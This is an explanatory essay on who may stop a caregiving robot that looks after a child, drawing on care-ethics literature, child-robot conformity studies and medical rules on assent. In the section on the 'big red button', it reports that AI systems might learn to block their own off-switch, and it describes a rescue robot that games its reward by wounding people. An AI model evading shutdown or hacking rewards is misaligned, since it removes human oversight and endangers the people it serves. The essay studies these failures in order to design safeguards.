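# Moral e-stops for caregiving robots: who may stop a robot that looks after a child, and how the stop could work

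## What is a caregiving robot, and what would a moral e-stop be?

A caregiving robot does part of the work of looking after a person. The work may be physical, such as feeding, washing or lifting, or it may be supervision, teaching or company. The cared-for person may be a child, a patient or an older adult, but someone else usually gives the orders, such as a parent, a nurse or the manager of a care home. If the cared-for person dislikes what the robot is doing, it is then unclear whether the robot should stop and who gets to decide. A moral e-stop (emergency stop) is a stop that someone uses because the robot's conduct is unwelcome or wrong, even though the robot is working as its makers intended.

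People have long wanted to build robot nannies. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey described manufacturers in South Korea and Japan racing to build an affordable one. These robots kept preschool children occupied with video games, quizzes and simple conversation, while a carer watched and listened remotely through the robot. Their worries in *The crying shame of robot nannies* included robots restraining children and who would be accountable. Shortages of human carers sustain interest in such robots. *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots* puts the US shortfall in 2040 at 355,000 paid caregivers and 11 million relatives and friends who look after older people unpaid. Almost a third of US parents who look for childcare already have difficulty finding it.

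### Robots on sale, on trial and in development

Most of the home robots that a family could order in late 2026 do not look after anyone. NEO, a humanoid from the US-Norwegian company 1X, does chores. It costs $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, with US deliveries starting in 2026 and other countries to follow from 2027, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that makers have not disclosed how many consumer humanoids they have shipped, so the number in homes is unknown. NEO's owners can already book a company expert to supervise the robot remotely through chores it cannot yet manage alone, and this supervisor is one of the people who might hold a stop. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset for chores such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher and folding a sweater,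 according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

Other products come closer to care. In September, Qiyuan Robotics of Shanghai expected to deliver its Q1 soon. The Q1 is a robot for company and entertainment that is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) quotes the parent firm's chief executive as saying that it is small partly for safety. Massage robots come closer still, since they press on a person's body. They are used mostly in wellness centres, physiotherapy shops and nursing homes, and they cost too much for most households, according to 人民日报海外版's report from a technology fair in Wuzhen in November, *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026).

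Hubei Giga World Robot, a company in Wuhan, has the most ambitious plan for household trials. In June it announced that it would place 100 humanoids in ordinary homes, free of charge, starting in the third quarter of 2026. In the company's promotional video, the robot makes the bed, fries tomatoes and eggs, cleans the toilet and feeds the fish. The robots are offered for housework, but the company wants households of varied family structure, so some will probably include children. One applicant, a working mother who also cares for elderly parents, wanted the robot so that she could spend more time with her two children. The company advertises the robot's persistence as a strength, and a vice-president said that it keeps working until the task is finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it (闫, 2026, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*). That is useful for folding laundry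 but could be a problem around children, because a child who grabs the robot's arm is also disrupting it.

Most robots meant for children's care and teaching have only been announced so far. Mind Children, an American startup, is developing Codey, a small humanoid that would help pupils learn, remind older people to take their medicine and adjust its replies to the listener's mood. In *Humanoid, z którym zostawisz dzieci i dziadków. Tak będzie wyglądała przyszłość?*, Kowal (2026) doubts whether handing children and grandparents to machines is a good idea. In *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026), experts interviewed for a Singapore broadcaster expect humanoid tutors and eldercare companions soon. They worry most about children and older people becoming attached to the robots or believing what they say.

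### How reliable home robots are

In the latest test, in September 2026, the Californian humanoid maker Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered and had the robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. They had practised these tasks elsewhere, but not with these rooms or objects. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%). An otherwise identical system that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human-behaviour data succeeded in 9%. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, partial work earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a human failed the whole trial.

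That leaves 183 failures. The score can't be converted into an accident rate, because it counts a toy left under the sofa the same as a person rushing in to prevent a collision. But 56% is low for household use. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) suggest that a robot would need a success rate above 90% on laundry and cleaning to open a large consumer market. They estimate that the best warehouse robots exceed 99%. Of the six household jobs they examined, only laundry folding and tidying were close to real use in February. The other four were cooking, kitchen cleaning, watering plants and taking out the rubbish.

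None of those six jobs involves touching a person. A towel doesn't react to being handled, and the robot can drop it and start again. On care itself, Salvador points to a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. She notes that the review does not establish that today's humanoids can give personal care safely. Short trials would not settle that either. For aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends long deployments in which the team logs every missed docking and dropped network connection, and how long the robot takes to recover. A dropped connection is a nuisance when the robot is fetching a cup, but it is considerably worse if the only person able to stop the robot is in another city.

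Industry expectations follow the same order. The companies and researchers 人民日报海外版 interviewed expect the first robots to enter ordinary homes within three to five years, where they would patrol the house, fetch things, do simple tidying or give older people non-medical help. That list doesn't include childcare, so the case of a robot that washes or feeds a child at home should be thought through before such robots arrive.

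### From emergency stop to moral e-stop

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine at once, whatever the machine is doing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt running systems, uses the red button beside an escalator as its simplest case. Anyone can see the danger without expertise and press the button without permission. Stopping is also generally safe, because an escalator at rest is in what engineers call a safe state, where the machine can do no further harm. The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems, requiring that people be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar.

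All of this assumes a problem that any bystander would recognise. A moral e-stop covers cases where nothing has broken. For example, a robot might wash an old man's hair at the right time, with warm water and the correct pressure, when he does not want it washed. A similar case in medicine is the implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. A patient close to death may ask the doctors to switch it off, even though it works perfectly, because they do not want the shocks.

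The phrase "moral e-stop" has no settled definition. The working definition refers to actions that are unwelcome and wrong, but an action can be one without the other. Brushing a reluctant child's teeth is unwelcome but probably right. If the robot let the same child watch cartoons until midnight, that would be wrong, but the child would welcome it, so someone else would have to object. Using the stop makes the robot cease what it is doing while people find out whether the objector is correct.

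A moral e-stop also differs from a robot's own checks on its actions. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot with a list of forbidden actions and forbidden outcomes. If told to destroy a mug, it refuses because destroying things is on the list. If told to destroy "the notebook" when there are two, it explains that it may destroy neither and waits. Such a robot judges an action before taking it, and its judgement can only be as good as the list. No sensible list would forbid toothbrushing, but toothbrushing becomes objectionable on a particular evening when the child has had enough, and nobody can write that down in advance.

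Perez argues that, besides a button, any stop needs answers about who may interrupt, on what grounds, and whose knowledge counts. He writes about AI agents in general, but the question of whose knowledge counts bears directly on care. Every rider can see that a sleeve has caught in an escalator, but the person being brushed is the first to know whether the brush hurts, and a four-year-old may not have the words to say so.

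### The child, the toothbrush and the absent parent

Take one household. A robot is brushing a four-year-old's teeth. The child says "stop". A seven-year-old sibling is watching from the bathroom door, and the parent is at work. The robot is doing what the parent asked, at the pressure the manufacturer chose, and brushing is good for the child. Missing one evening would do little damage; missing most evenings would. "Stop" might mean that the brush has hit a sore gum, that the toothpaste tastes bad, or that the child would rather be playing. Several parties could have stop authority, the standing to make the robot halt:

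- The four-year-old feels the brush and is the one who objected. A child of that age cannot give consent, which requires someone legally and mentally able to give it, but can still show assent or dissent, agreement or objection that counts morally without being a legal decision.
- Both children might hold it together. The sibling can see the scene and may know the difference between this child's real distress and the usual bedtime fuss.
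- The parent has legal responsibility and knows the child best, but learns of the "stop" only if a message arrives and someone reads it.
- A remote supervisor, of the kind 1X provides for chores, could watch through the robot's cameras and halt it in seconds. This person is a stranger to the family and works for the company.
- The manufacturer is not watching at all. It can build in limits on force and duration, and it may be able to disable every robot of that model.
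- The robot has sensors at the point of contact and could halt by its own rules, with no human decision.

Who may stop the robot matters more here than it would between two adults, partly because the child cannot simply push the robot's arm away.

Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) describes a related case in which a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine while the supervising doctor cannot be reached. The doctor, like the parent in the toothbrushing case, is not there to decide. But the patient is asking the robot to do something that needs approval, where a mistake could be fatal, while the child is asking it to stop, which on most evenings would only leave a tooth badly brushed.

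### Halting, restarting and setting the rules

In that bathroom, "Who is in charge of the robot?" combines three questions: who may stop it, who may restart it, and who sets its rules beforehand. The answers can be different people. On an escalator, for example, any rider may press the stop button, staff normally restart the machine, and neither group decided how fast the steps should move.

Suppose the four-year-old may stop the robot. If it resumes by itself ten seconds later, the child has only paused it. If only the parent may restart it, the robot stays stopped, but the child may stand there with a mouth full of foam until the parent looks at a phone. Letting the seven-year-old restart it would be quicker, but would put one child in charge of what a machine does to another. The law offers little guidance on restarting. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States,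 Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

Rules set beforehand determine what the robot may do before anyone objects: how hard it may press, whether it may steady the child's head, how long it may continue, and what counts as a "stop". The manufacturer will fix some of these rules for every household and leave others to the parent. Whoever sets the rules can also use them to take away someone's power to stop the robot. If a parent, tired of half-brushed teeth, tells the robot to ignore "stop" for the first two minutes, the child can still say the word but has no stop authority for those two minutes. A manufacturer could make the same change in every home with one software update.

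## Why should a person hold the stop, and not the robot?

The main argument against letting the robot decide when to stop is that it has far more power than the child and nobody holds it accountable for how it uses that power. There is still a fair case for letting the robot hold the stop. It is always in the room, it has sensors where the brush meets the gum, and it can halt before a parent finds a phone, so nobody else would need a button if engineers could teach it when to stop.

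### The argument from unequal power

Five facts about the robot and the child make up the argument, and some of them matter more than others.

A four-year-old can often stop a human carer by squirming and pushing, but that won't work against a robot that can lift an adult into bed. Makers can keep a companion robot small and light, but a robot that bathes or carries children has to be strong enough to hold one. With a robot that strong, the child's refusal works only if the robot responds to it.

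A robot does not tire, so it carries on until its program ends. An adult brushing a screaming child's teeth at bedtime eventually gives up and accepts a half-finished job, which sets a crude limit on how long anything unwelcome can last. But tiredness also makes adults dangerous, and a robot will not slap a child at the end of a long day. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, warn against comparing robots with an idealised parent, and they think a neutral robot would arguably be better than a violent or aggressive carer.

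A caregiving robot holds more information about a child than the child has about it. Sharkey and Sharkey describe PaPeRo, a Japanese childcare robot that could locate several children at once from the ultrasonic tags they wore, and note that a robot could record a child's entire life. They also cite a study in which Sherry Turkle and her colleagues introduced 60 children aged five to thirteen to two robots at MIT. When one of the robots failed to speak, the children explained that it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep, beliefs that make it hard for a child to notice a fault. The children's view hardly seemed to change when the researchers showed them how the machines worked.

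Nobody can shame or punish a robot. A nanny who goes too far risks angering the parents, losing her job and possibly being prosecuted, and she knows this while deciding whether to carry on. Sharkey and Sharkey compare blaming a robot to holding a knife responsible for a murder. The blame has to fall on people, and Sharkey and Sharkey foresee a long chain of candidates, from the parent and the manufacturer to the programmers and the researchers behind the components. Evers and Farisco add that a robot can display joy without feeling any. It can presumably display concern without feeling any too, so it will not stop because a child's crying upsets it.

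Finally, the child trusts the robot. Researchers put a small humanoid called QRIO in a day-care centre for five months. Children aged 10 to 24 months touched it more than they touched or hugged a teddy bear, and the researchers concluded that the toddlers had come to treat it as a peer. This affection makes a child easier to look after, but it may also make the child slower to object when the robot does something wrong.

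Much of this is also true of parents, who are stronger than a four-year-old, know far more about the child than the child knows about them, and have the child's trust. Yet few people think a parent must stop whenever the child objects. The robot is different because it doesn't tire or answer to anyone. If a father ignores "stop" and finishes the brushing, someone can ask him why, and he may feel bad about it the next day. So the argument is mostly about accountability, and the robot's strength determines how much is at stake.

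Courts can punish manufacturers, and fear of a lawsuit will probably make a company more careful about design, much as fear of dismissal makes a nanny more careful. But a lawsuit comes long after the event and can't help a child who has the brush in their mouth now.

Unequal power is also only a reason to deny the robot the final say on whether to continue when someone objects. The argument still allows the robot to halt by itself when its sensors register too much force, because halting uses less of its power over the child. A sensible division of authority would let the robot add stops of its own but never refuse a person's. (Whether a machine could have reason to accept a stop that it calculates to be mistaken is a question for formal models.) The argument doesn't settle which person should have stop authority, since a child, a parent or a paid supervisor would all satisfy it.

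### What else may a robot prevent?

A robot might also keep a child from doing something. Sharkey and Sharkey start with a child about to run into heavy traffic, whom almost everyone would want the robot to stop. They then consider a robot that takes matches out of a child's hands, or stands between the child and a fire. All of these seem reasonable, but each requires the robot to decide that an activity is dangerous and to use its body to prevent it. The same robot could take away a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* they add an older woman whose robot removes a bottle of alcohol in case she gets drunk and falls. They warn that restraint to avoid harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

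A slippery-slope argument needs a reason why one step would lead to the next, and here the reason is how the robot is built. A robot that can hold a child back at the kerb needs a list of dangerous activities and permission to use force to stop anything on it. Once a company has built that, adding doughnuts to the list is a small change, and each addition will sound sensible when someone proposes it. There is also reason to think people can stop partway, since families already accept that a childminder may grab a child who runs towards a road but may not lock the child in a bedroom. The risk is real if the manufacturer can add to the list without telling anyone, but much smaller if parents can read the list and remove items.

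A longer list would not make the robot's judgement good either, because the right response depends on who is doing something and why. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. If an older adult opens it, a carer should normally do nothing, and certainly shouldn't jump on them, but if that person has severe suicidal tendencies, restraint may be obligatory. With someone in the early stages of dementia who still lives at home, even a warning may be out of place, while with a young child the carer should move the knives out of reach. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that programmers could ever anticipate enough of these situations. A human carer who sees a child piling up blocks beneath a window can guess that the child wants to reach the handle, but a robot may register only a child playing with blocks.

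Sharkey and Sharkey also object that a robot that keeps an older adult from leaving certain rooms could amount to imprisonment at home without trial. Carers can already restrict an adult's liberty in some circumstances, but only through legal procedures, and a robot's software could confine someone in the same way without a hearing. Children's liberty is more limited to begin with, but Sharkey and Sharkey note that children need freedom to explore to develop normally, and that robots cannot weigh this need against safety.

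The kerb is a difficult case for giving the child a stop, because the robot's grip keeps the child safe there and a child who shouts "stop" is asking it to let go. If the robot always obeyed, the child would end up in the road. Sharkey and Sharkey say that a person operating the robot remotely would be irresponsible not to use the grip. Their doubts begin when the robot acts on its own classification of the danger, but a robot at a kerb has no time to phone anyone. One compromise would be to let it hold a child briefly, only for dangers that an adult has named beforehand, and to make it call an adult who can order it to let go.

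### Bryson's reply

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, wrote a commentary on the robot-nanny paper titled *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*. She agrees with much of the paper, including that robots can't be liable, because they are tools that parents own and companies sell, but she disagrees about how bad things are likely to get. She argues that no company wants liability for damage to children, so companies will undersell their robots, marketing them as toys or monitoring devices and printing disclaimers that tell parents not to leave a child unsupervised. Responsibility will then rest with the parent or another adult, as it does now when a child spends too long in front of the television.

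Joanna Bryson expects parents to treat robots much as they treat television. They will notice that the robot keeps the child busy and will ignore some of the official advice, but they won't assume that it provides enough care. Someone responsible will always have to be near enough to handle emergencies, though robots may change how much attention that person can give to other things, or how many children one person can manage. She worries that some children may come to prefer robots, whose responses are far more predictable than a person's, and that this would harm their bonds with parents and friends. She also thinks robots might benefit children in ways nobody has predicted. Her later *Wired* essay with Ronny Bogani also describes both drawbacks and advantages, according to Hertie School's *In Wired, Joanna J. Bryson discusses the future of AI for childcare*.

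Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, accepted her point about marketing. They said they had described near-exclusive robot care on purpose, as an engineer tests a system until it breaks and then works backwards to find where the trouble began. But her prediction also worried them. If companies sell the robot for something else, it can become a carer without parents noticing. It starts by helping a parent in the kitchen, then does more and more of the minding as it is upgraded and parents come to trust it.

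Events so far fit both accounts. The humanoid robots now reaching homes are marketed as able to fold laundry, as Bryson's argument would predict. Some of those homes will have children, which is how the stealthy route would begin.

Bryson's reply mostly supports giving a person the stop. If the robot is a tool and an adult is responsible for its use, that adult needs a way to halt it. But this depends on the adult being nearby, and it is not obvious how near they must be. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss a British case in which two parents went to work and left a 16-month-old alone at home for up to three hours, on about three occasions. The child was not physically harmed, but the parents received two-year prison sentences. Prosecution would have been very unlikely if they had been in another room with a baby monitor. Leaving a child with a robot that has a camera, an alarm and a speaker falls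 somewhere between these situations, and Sharkey and Sharkey think negligence would be hard to prove if the parents could reach the child within a couple of minutes. But two minutes is a long time for a child to wait if the robot is hurting them. A disclaimer on the box may settle who is liable, but it doesn't ensure that an adult is close enough to press the stop button.

Evers and Farisco take a middle position and would judge a childcare robot by the type of care it gives, the context and how much it is used. They have little concern about a robot that sings lullabies for ten minutes, but are more cautious about robots that take over the touch, eye contact and emotional response that an infant's brain needs to develop. They also recommend tighter restrictions for children than for adults, since harm at an early age may last longer. Applied to the stop, the same reasoning would require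 a person to supervise a robot that bathes a child, but not one that only sings.

### Do children go along with robots?

Of these claims, researchers have most directly tested the claim that children trust robots. It matters because a child who defers to the robot may never press the stop button, even if it is large.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. The participant says aloud which of three lines matches a target line. The answer is easy to see, but the others at the table answer first, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of those rounds. In the 2018 study, the others at the table were three Nao robots, 58 centimetres tall, which glanced at the participant now and then after answering.

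They tested 60 adults, 20 of them alone, 20 with three people who were in on the experiment and 20 with the robots. The human group made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did worse than the children alone on the 12 rigged rounds but no worse on the other six, so distraction alone can't explain the result. On the rigged rounds, 74% of these children's wrong answers (not of all their answers) matched the robots' answer. Because two of the three lines were wrong, about half of random mistakes would have matched by chance.

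The experiment had no group of children sitting with other children, so it can't show whether robots sway a child more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues concede this and reply that robots will usually belong to someone and may carry that person's authority. This is a good reply for the home, where a parent has bought the robot and told the child to cooperate with it.

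A second experiment from the same year, *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018), had more mixed results. It involved 40 children aged four to ten and a talking doll called My Friend Cayla, which a researcher operated from a phone. Each child judged whether five things were OK, such as hitting another child or standing up during story time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with either the doll or an adult, and answered again after hearing their partner call everything OK. The rest answered twice with no partner. The doll shifted some answers on the moral questions, such as hitting and teasing, but had no clear effect on the questions about social convention. The adult had the opposite pattern of influence.

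Thirty-one of the children then took part in a test of disobedience. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked the child not to look, and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open the box, with increasingly direct prompts.

| Who was with the child | Children | Average wait before opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
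| An adult who urged the child to open it | 12 | 3 min 51 s |
| The doll, with the same prompts | 8 | 4 min 58 s |

Eight children opened the box early, and six of them were with the adult. The doll had practically no effect. Some children told it off, and one moved the box out of its way and explained that they had to wait. The doll group had only eight children, and the doll looks and sounds like a toddler, so the study can't show that children would resist a larger robot with an adult voice. Williams and colleagues expect a machine that seems adult to be more effective.

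In the box experiment, nearly all the children went on obeying a researcher who had left the room, whether they were alone or with a doll that urged them to break the researcher's rule. A caregiving robot will mostly be carrying out an adult's rule, so a child whose parent has said "let the robot brush your teeth" may put up with a sore gum out of the same obedience. Nobody has tested that directly, and neither experiment involved a robot touching a child.

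Both studies date from 2018 and used robots with scripted lines or a hidden operator. Robots that hold real conversations might be more persuasive, or children who have grown up with chatbots might be harder to sway. No direct replication with conversational robots seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who resist a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, says that children under ten tend to conform to robots, but this is a summary of earlier experiments. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi examine how a robot's mental capacities shape children's trust in it, which is a reason not to assume the 2018 numbers apply to cleverer robots.

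The 2018 title's claim that adults resist is less certain. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarizes conflicting results: Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, while Salomons and colleagues used a different set-up and found that people did conform to a group of robots. A parent or remote supervisor may be less suggestible than a seven-year-old, but could still be swayed by a robot that seems confident.

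### Does the button come too late?

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, have a different objection to the stop. Their paper *The “big red button” is too late* responds to proposals for keeping an AI system from interfering with its own off-switch. The proposals deal with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions earn reward. If people keep interrupting such a system, it may learn to avoid interruption, for instance by blocking the button. Arnold and Scheutz are willing to assume that researchers can solve this, but they object that people would still need to know when to press the button. If people press it after the robot has started to misbehave, some harm has already happened. To press it beforehand, they need some way to see the misbehaviour coming.

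They propose an "ethical core", a layer of software underneath the robot's main AI system, which that system can neither detect nor alter. It works roughly as follows:

1. At irregular intervals, the core builds a simulation that matches what the robot's sensors are currently picking up.
2. It copies the robot's AI system and runs the copy inside the simulation, while the original carries on with its work.
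3. It presents the copy with a morally difficult situation for which the designers already have a right answer.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core deletes it and the robot continues. If the copy fails, the core takes control of the real robot, puts it in a safe state and shuts it down.

One example is a rescue robot that earns credit for each wounded person it reports, and learns that it can quickly earn more by wounding people. An operator with a stop button would discover this only after the robot had hurt someone. Repeated tests in simulation would probably reveal it before anyone was hurt.

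Arnold and Scheutz are right about a fault like that, and about harm that happens in an instant, such as a robot dropping a child, because no one can press a button fast enough. Both cases call for testing before and during use. But much of the harm in caregiving builds up more slowly. If a child says "stop" two seconds into an unpleasant brushing, stopping then still spares the child the rest.

The ethical core would also miss most of the situations that a moral e-stop covers, just as a list of forbidden actions does. Each simulated test needs a right answer in advance, and a robot that brushes a child's teeth gently for two minutes would pass even if the child had a sore gum that evening. Arnold and Scheutz touch on this difficulty when they mention a robot that has to carry a child with a broken leg to the doctor. Carrying the child is right even though it causes pain, so a rule against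 causing pain is not enough. They don't want the robot to be able to rewrite its rules about what counts as a child, pain or a justified exception, so someone else has to write those rules, but they don't specify who.

They argue against relying on the button alone, so their objection does not rule out a stop, and they do not claim that it does. They call the button "just one form of back-up", and their own design ends in a shutdown. They add that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour, and they would prefer a robot whose rules engineers can inspect and verify from the start. One of their questions applies to any stop, including their own: once the robot is frozen, how does anyone weigh the risk of switching it back on? Testing might help, since a parent at work who has stopped the robot remotely could at least check whether it had begun to behave oddly before restarting it.

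### What care staff say about oversight

The people most likely to supervise caregiving robots in hospitals have views on this. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four robots, one each for delivering supplies, helping patients into bed, measuring vital signs and helping people walk. They rated each robot and could answer open questions about risks and ethics.

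They liked the robots on the whole. Even the robot that helps patients into bed got average overall ratings of 5.5 out of 7 in the United States and 6.1 in Mexico and Chile, although staff expected it to be less useful than the delivery and vital-signs robots. Several feared that it would malfunction or drop someone. None of the open questions mentioned a stop or a supervisor, yet participants frequently brought up human oversight. One wrote that oversight of the bed robot should always continue, "ensuring staff can intervene if needed". Participants also stressed that caregivers should remain responsible for decisions about a patient's health, and some asked who would be liable if a robot hurt a child. In all three countries, many were sceptical about using robots with children or psychiatric patients, who might not understand what the machine was and might be frightened or hurt.

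The participants gave opinions on videos of robots they had not worked with. Some worried about losing jobs to robots, which gave them another reason to want a human in charge. Their answers are better evidence of what staff would accept than of what keeps patients safe.

They are more informative about how much attention oversight requires. One participant pointed out that although the robot does the lifting, it does so slowly, and someone still has to watch it on a ward with many other patients. Sharkey and Sharkey make the same point about the home, where there is little point in a childcare robot if a busy parent has to monitor the child continuously anyway. Manufacturers will therefore be under pressure to let the supervisor look away. Another participant worried that employees would rely too heavily on the robot and miss clinical signs that call for human judgement. A supervisor who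 has lost the habit of noticing those signs will be worse at knowing when to press the stop button.

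## Should the robot halt whenever the child shows discomfort?

A robot should halt far more often than a parent would, but not every time the child is uncomfortable. Part of the disagreement is over the word "halt", which can mean pausing for a minute or giving up for the night. A pause does very little harm in most kinds of care. Giving up is harder to justify if the child needs the job done.

"Discomfort" is ambiguous too. A child may wince while her father takes out a splinter and still want him to carry on, while another child may be perfectly comfortable in the bath and want to get out. The rules that doctors and researchers follow are mostly about dissent, the child's objection, whether or not anything hurts. A wince without an objection is a reason to ask the child, whereas "stop" is a reason to stop. (How well a machine can detect either one is a separate problem.)

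### The case for always halting

The body is the child's, and the robot has no authority of its own to overrule the child. Parents have that authority because they are responsible for the child for years and have to live with what they decide. A parent could arguably lend the robot some of it, as parents do with a babysitter. But when a child starts screaming, a babysitter can consider what the parents would want now, while the robot is following instructions the parent gave without knowing this would happen.

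McBride (2020), in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Autistic Children*, argues that the child must decide whether to interact with the robot at all. He was criticising DREAM, a research project that used small Nao robots in therapy for autistic children. The therapy drew on applied behaviour analysis, which trains behaviour through repetition and reward. McBride says that emotional stimulation can overwhelm autistic children, and that they try to regain control by making repetitive movements, hiding, lashing out or shutting down. A robot that takes control away may therefore make the distress worse.

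A child who has shut down is quiet and easy to brush, wash or teach, so a robot could easily mistake the shutdown for cooperation. On McBride's account, shutting down may be the child's last remaining way to escape.

He allows exceptions, since he asks for an ethical justification whenever someone takes autonomy from the person in the robot's care, and sometimes there is one. He was also writing about therapy sessions, where a child who leaves loses whatever good the session would have done, whereas skipping every toothbrushing leads to tooth decay. His argument therefore applies most directly to play, teaching and conversation, and needs further support to cover washing or medicine.

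Many parents teach their children that they may say no to unwanted touch, which is hard to teach if "no" has no effect on a machine that touches the child every evening. The evidence on this is thin. *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, 2026) found that children whom a robot repeatedly failed to understand lost interest or went to find an adult. Misunderstanding a child is different from understanding "stop" and carrying on, but a small child may not be able to tell which has happened. Going to find an adult is a sensible response, but the child can't do that in the toothbrushing case, where the adult is at work and the robot has a brush in the child's mouth.

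### The case against

Small children often resist the care they need. Toddlers arch their backs in car seats, spit out antibiotics and run away from wet flannels, but sensible parents still fasten the seat belt. Objections at this age often pass within minutes and may have little to do with the care itself. A robot that stopped every time the child objected would leave the child dirty and sometimes ill.

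Halting whenever the child shows discomfort might also lead to more force later. If a child avoids brushing for months, a dentist may have to drill or remove teeth, which is far more unpleasant than brushing and harder to do gently. And a child who finds that crying ends toothbrushing will probably cry sooner the next evening. Supporters of halting expect a child whose objections are overridden to learn that objecting is useless, while opponents expect a child whose objections stop the robot to learn that objecting always works. No published experiment with a caregiving robot seems to have compared these effects.

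Dentists who treat patients with disabilities face a similar problem. According to *Rethinking Autonomy in Special Care Dentistry*, a clinician can't automatically treat resistance as informed refusal, because its meaning may be uncertain and depends on context. A patient who pushes the mirror away may be refusing treatment or may dislike the cold metal.

But this mostly shows that somebody should finish the job. If the robot halts and a father then straps the furious toddler into the car seat, the child still travels safely, and the father can explain afterwards why he overruled the child. The argument justifies a robot that carries on only if no adult can take over in time, which is true when a child is about to step off a kerb but seldom true when a child is being washed.

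The robot would be less useful to parents if it handed every difficult bath back to them. But the adults' convenience conflicts with the child's objection here, and medicine has rules for such conflicts.

### Consent, assent and dissent

In England and Wales, someone with parental responsibility normally consents to treatment for a child under 16, unless the child has "Gillick competence", meaning enough maturity and understanding to make the decision. As *Guidelines from the expert advisory committee on the Safety of Blood, Tissues* explains for blood transfusions, competence also depends on how risky and complex the treatment is. Doctors therefore assess it separately for each decision, and might find a child competent to refuse a plaster but not a transfusion.

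Assent requires less than consent. *Why children's research assent matters* describes it as a child's affirmative, voluntary agreement, based on information suited to the child's age and a genuine understanding of it. The World Health Organization recommends involving children in assent from about the age of seven. Researchers must respect dissent, however, and may not take a lack of dissent as agreement. The four-year-old in the bathroom is too young for a "yes" to carry much weight, but a "no" still counts, and silence doesn't give the robot permission.

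Children who agree to take part may also change their minds later. *Developing a prospective ethical governance framework for a discrete choice experiment* describes a planned study of children aged 6 to 12 around the time of surgery. The researchers will keep checking that each child still agrees, watching for children who repeatedly ask for reassurance, withdraw, lose interest in the picture tasks or start to answer inconsistently. *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, a trial of tablet games with four- to six-year-olds, used a simpler rule that children did not have to continue if they refused aloud, left the activity area or stayed disengaged.

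A stopping rule that depends partly on the child being able to leave would suit a robot that teaches or plays, but it works less well for one that washes or lifts. A child supported by a robot's arm can't walk out of the activity area, so the robot has to take smaller signs seriously, such as a closed mouth or a turned head.

Engineers will find few tested procedures to copy. Applied behaviour analysis, the approach McBride criticises, now has a literature on what a therapist should do when a child withdraws assent. But of the 187 studies in that field that Morris and colleagues examined, all of which included some assent procedure, only 28 (15%) described it in detail, according to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*. Medical researchers also have trouble following their own rules. Parents reported that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to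 join a randomised trial, and some children have said they felt unable to dissent or didn't know they were in a study.

### What doctors, nurses and researchers do when a child objects

The American paediatrician William Bartholome wrote the first draft of the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995). Under that statement, a doctor seeking a child's assent helps the child understand the illness as far as the child's age allows, explains what the treatment will be like, checks what the child has understood and whether anyone is applying pressure, and then asks whether the child is willing. A doctor who intends to go ahead whatever the answer should tell the child so and not pretend to ask.

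A robot could easily break that last rule, because designers like polite machines and "Shall we brush your teeth now?" sounds kinder than "It's time to brush your teeth." If the robot will brush the child's teeth either way, the question is deceptive, and the child will soon realize it.

Bartholome himself thought the academy hadn't gone far enough. As Crist reports in *Physician's Weekly*, he wanted doctors to always ask children for permission, and to apologise when they act against a child's wishes. A robot's apology would mean little because the robot feels no regret. But a parent could apologise for what the robot did on the parent's orders, and the child would at least learn that somebody had heard the objection.

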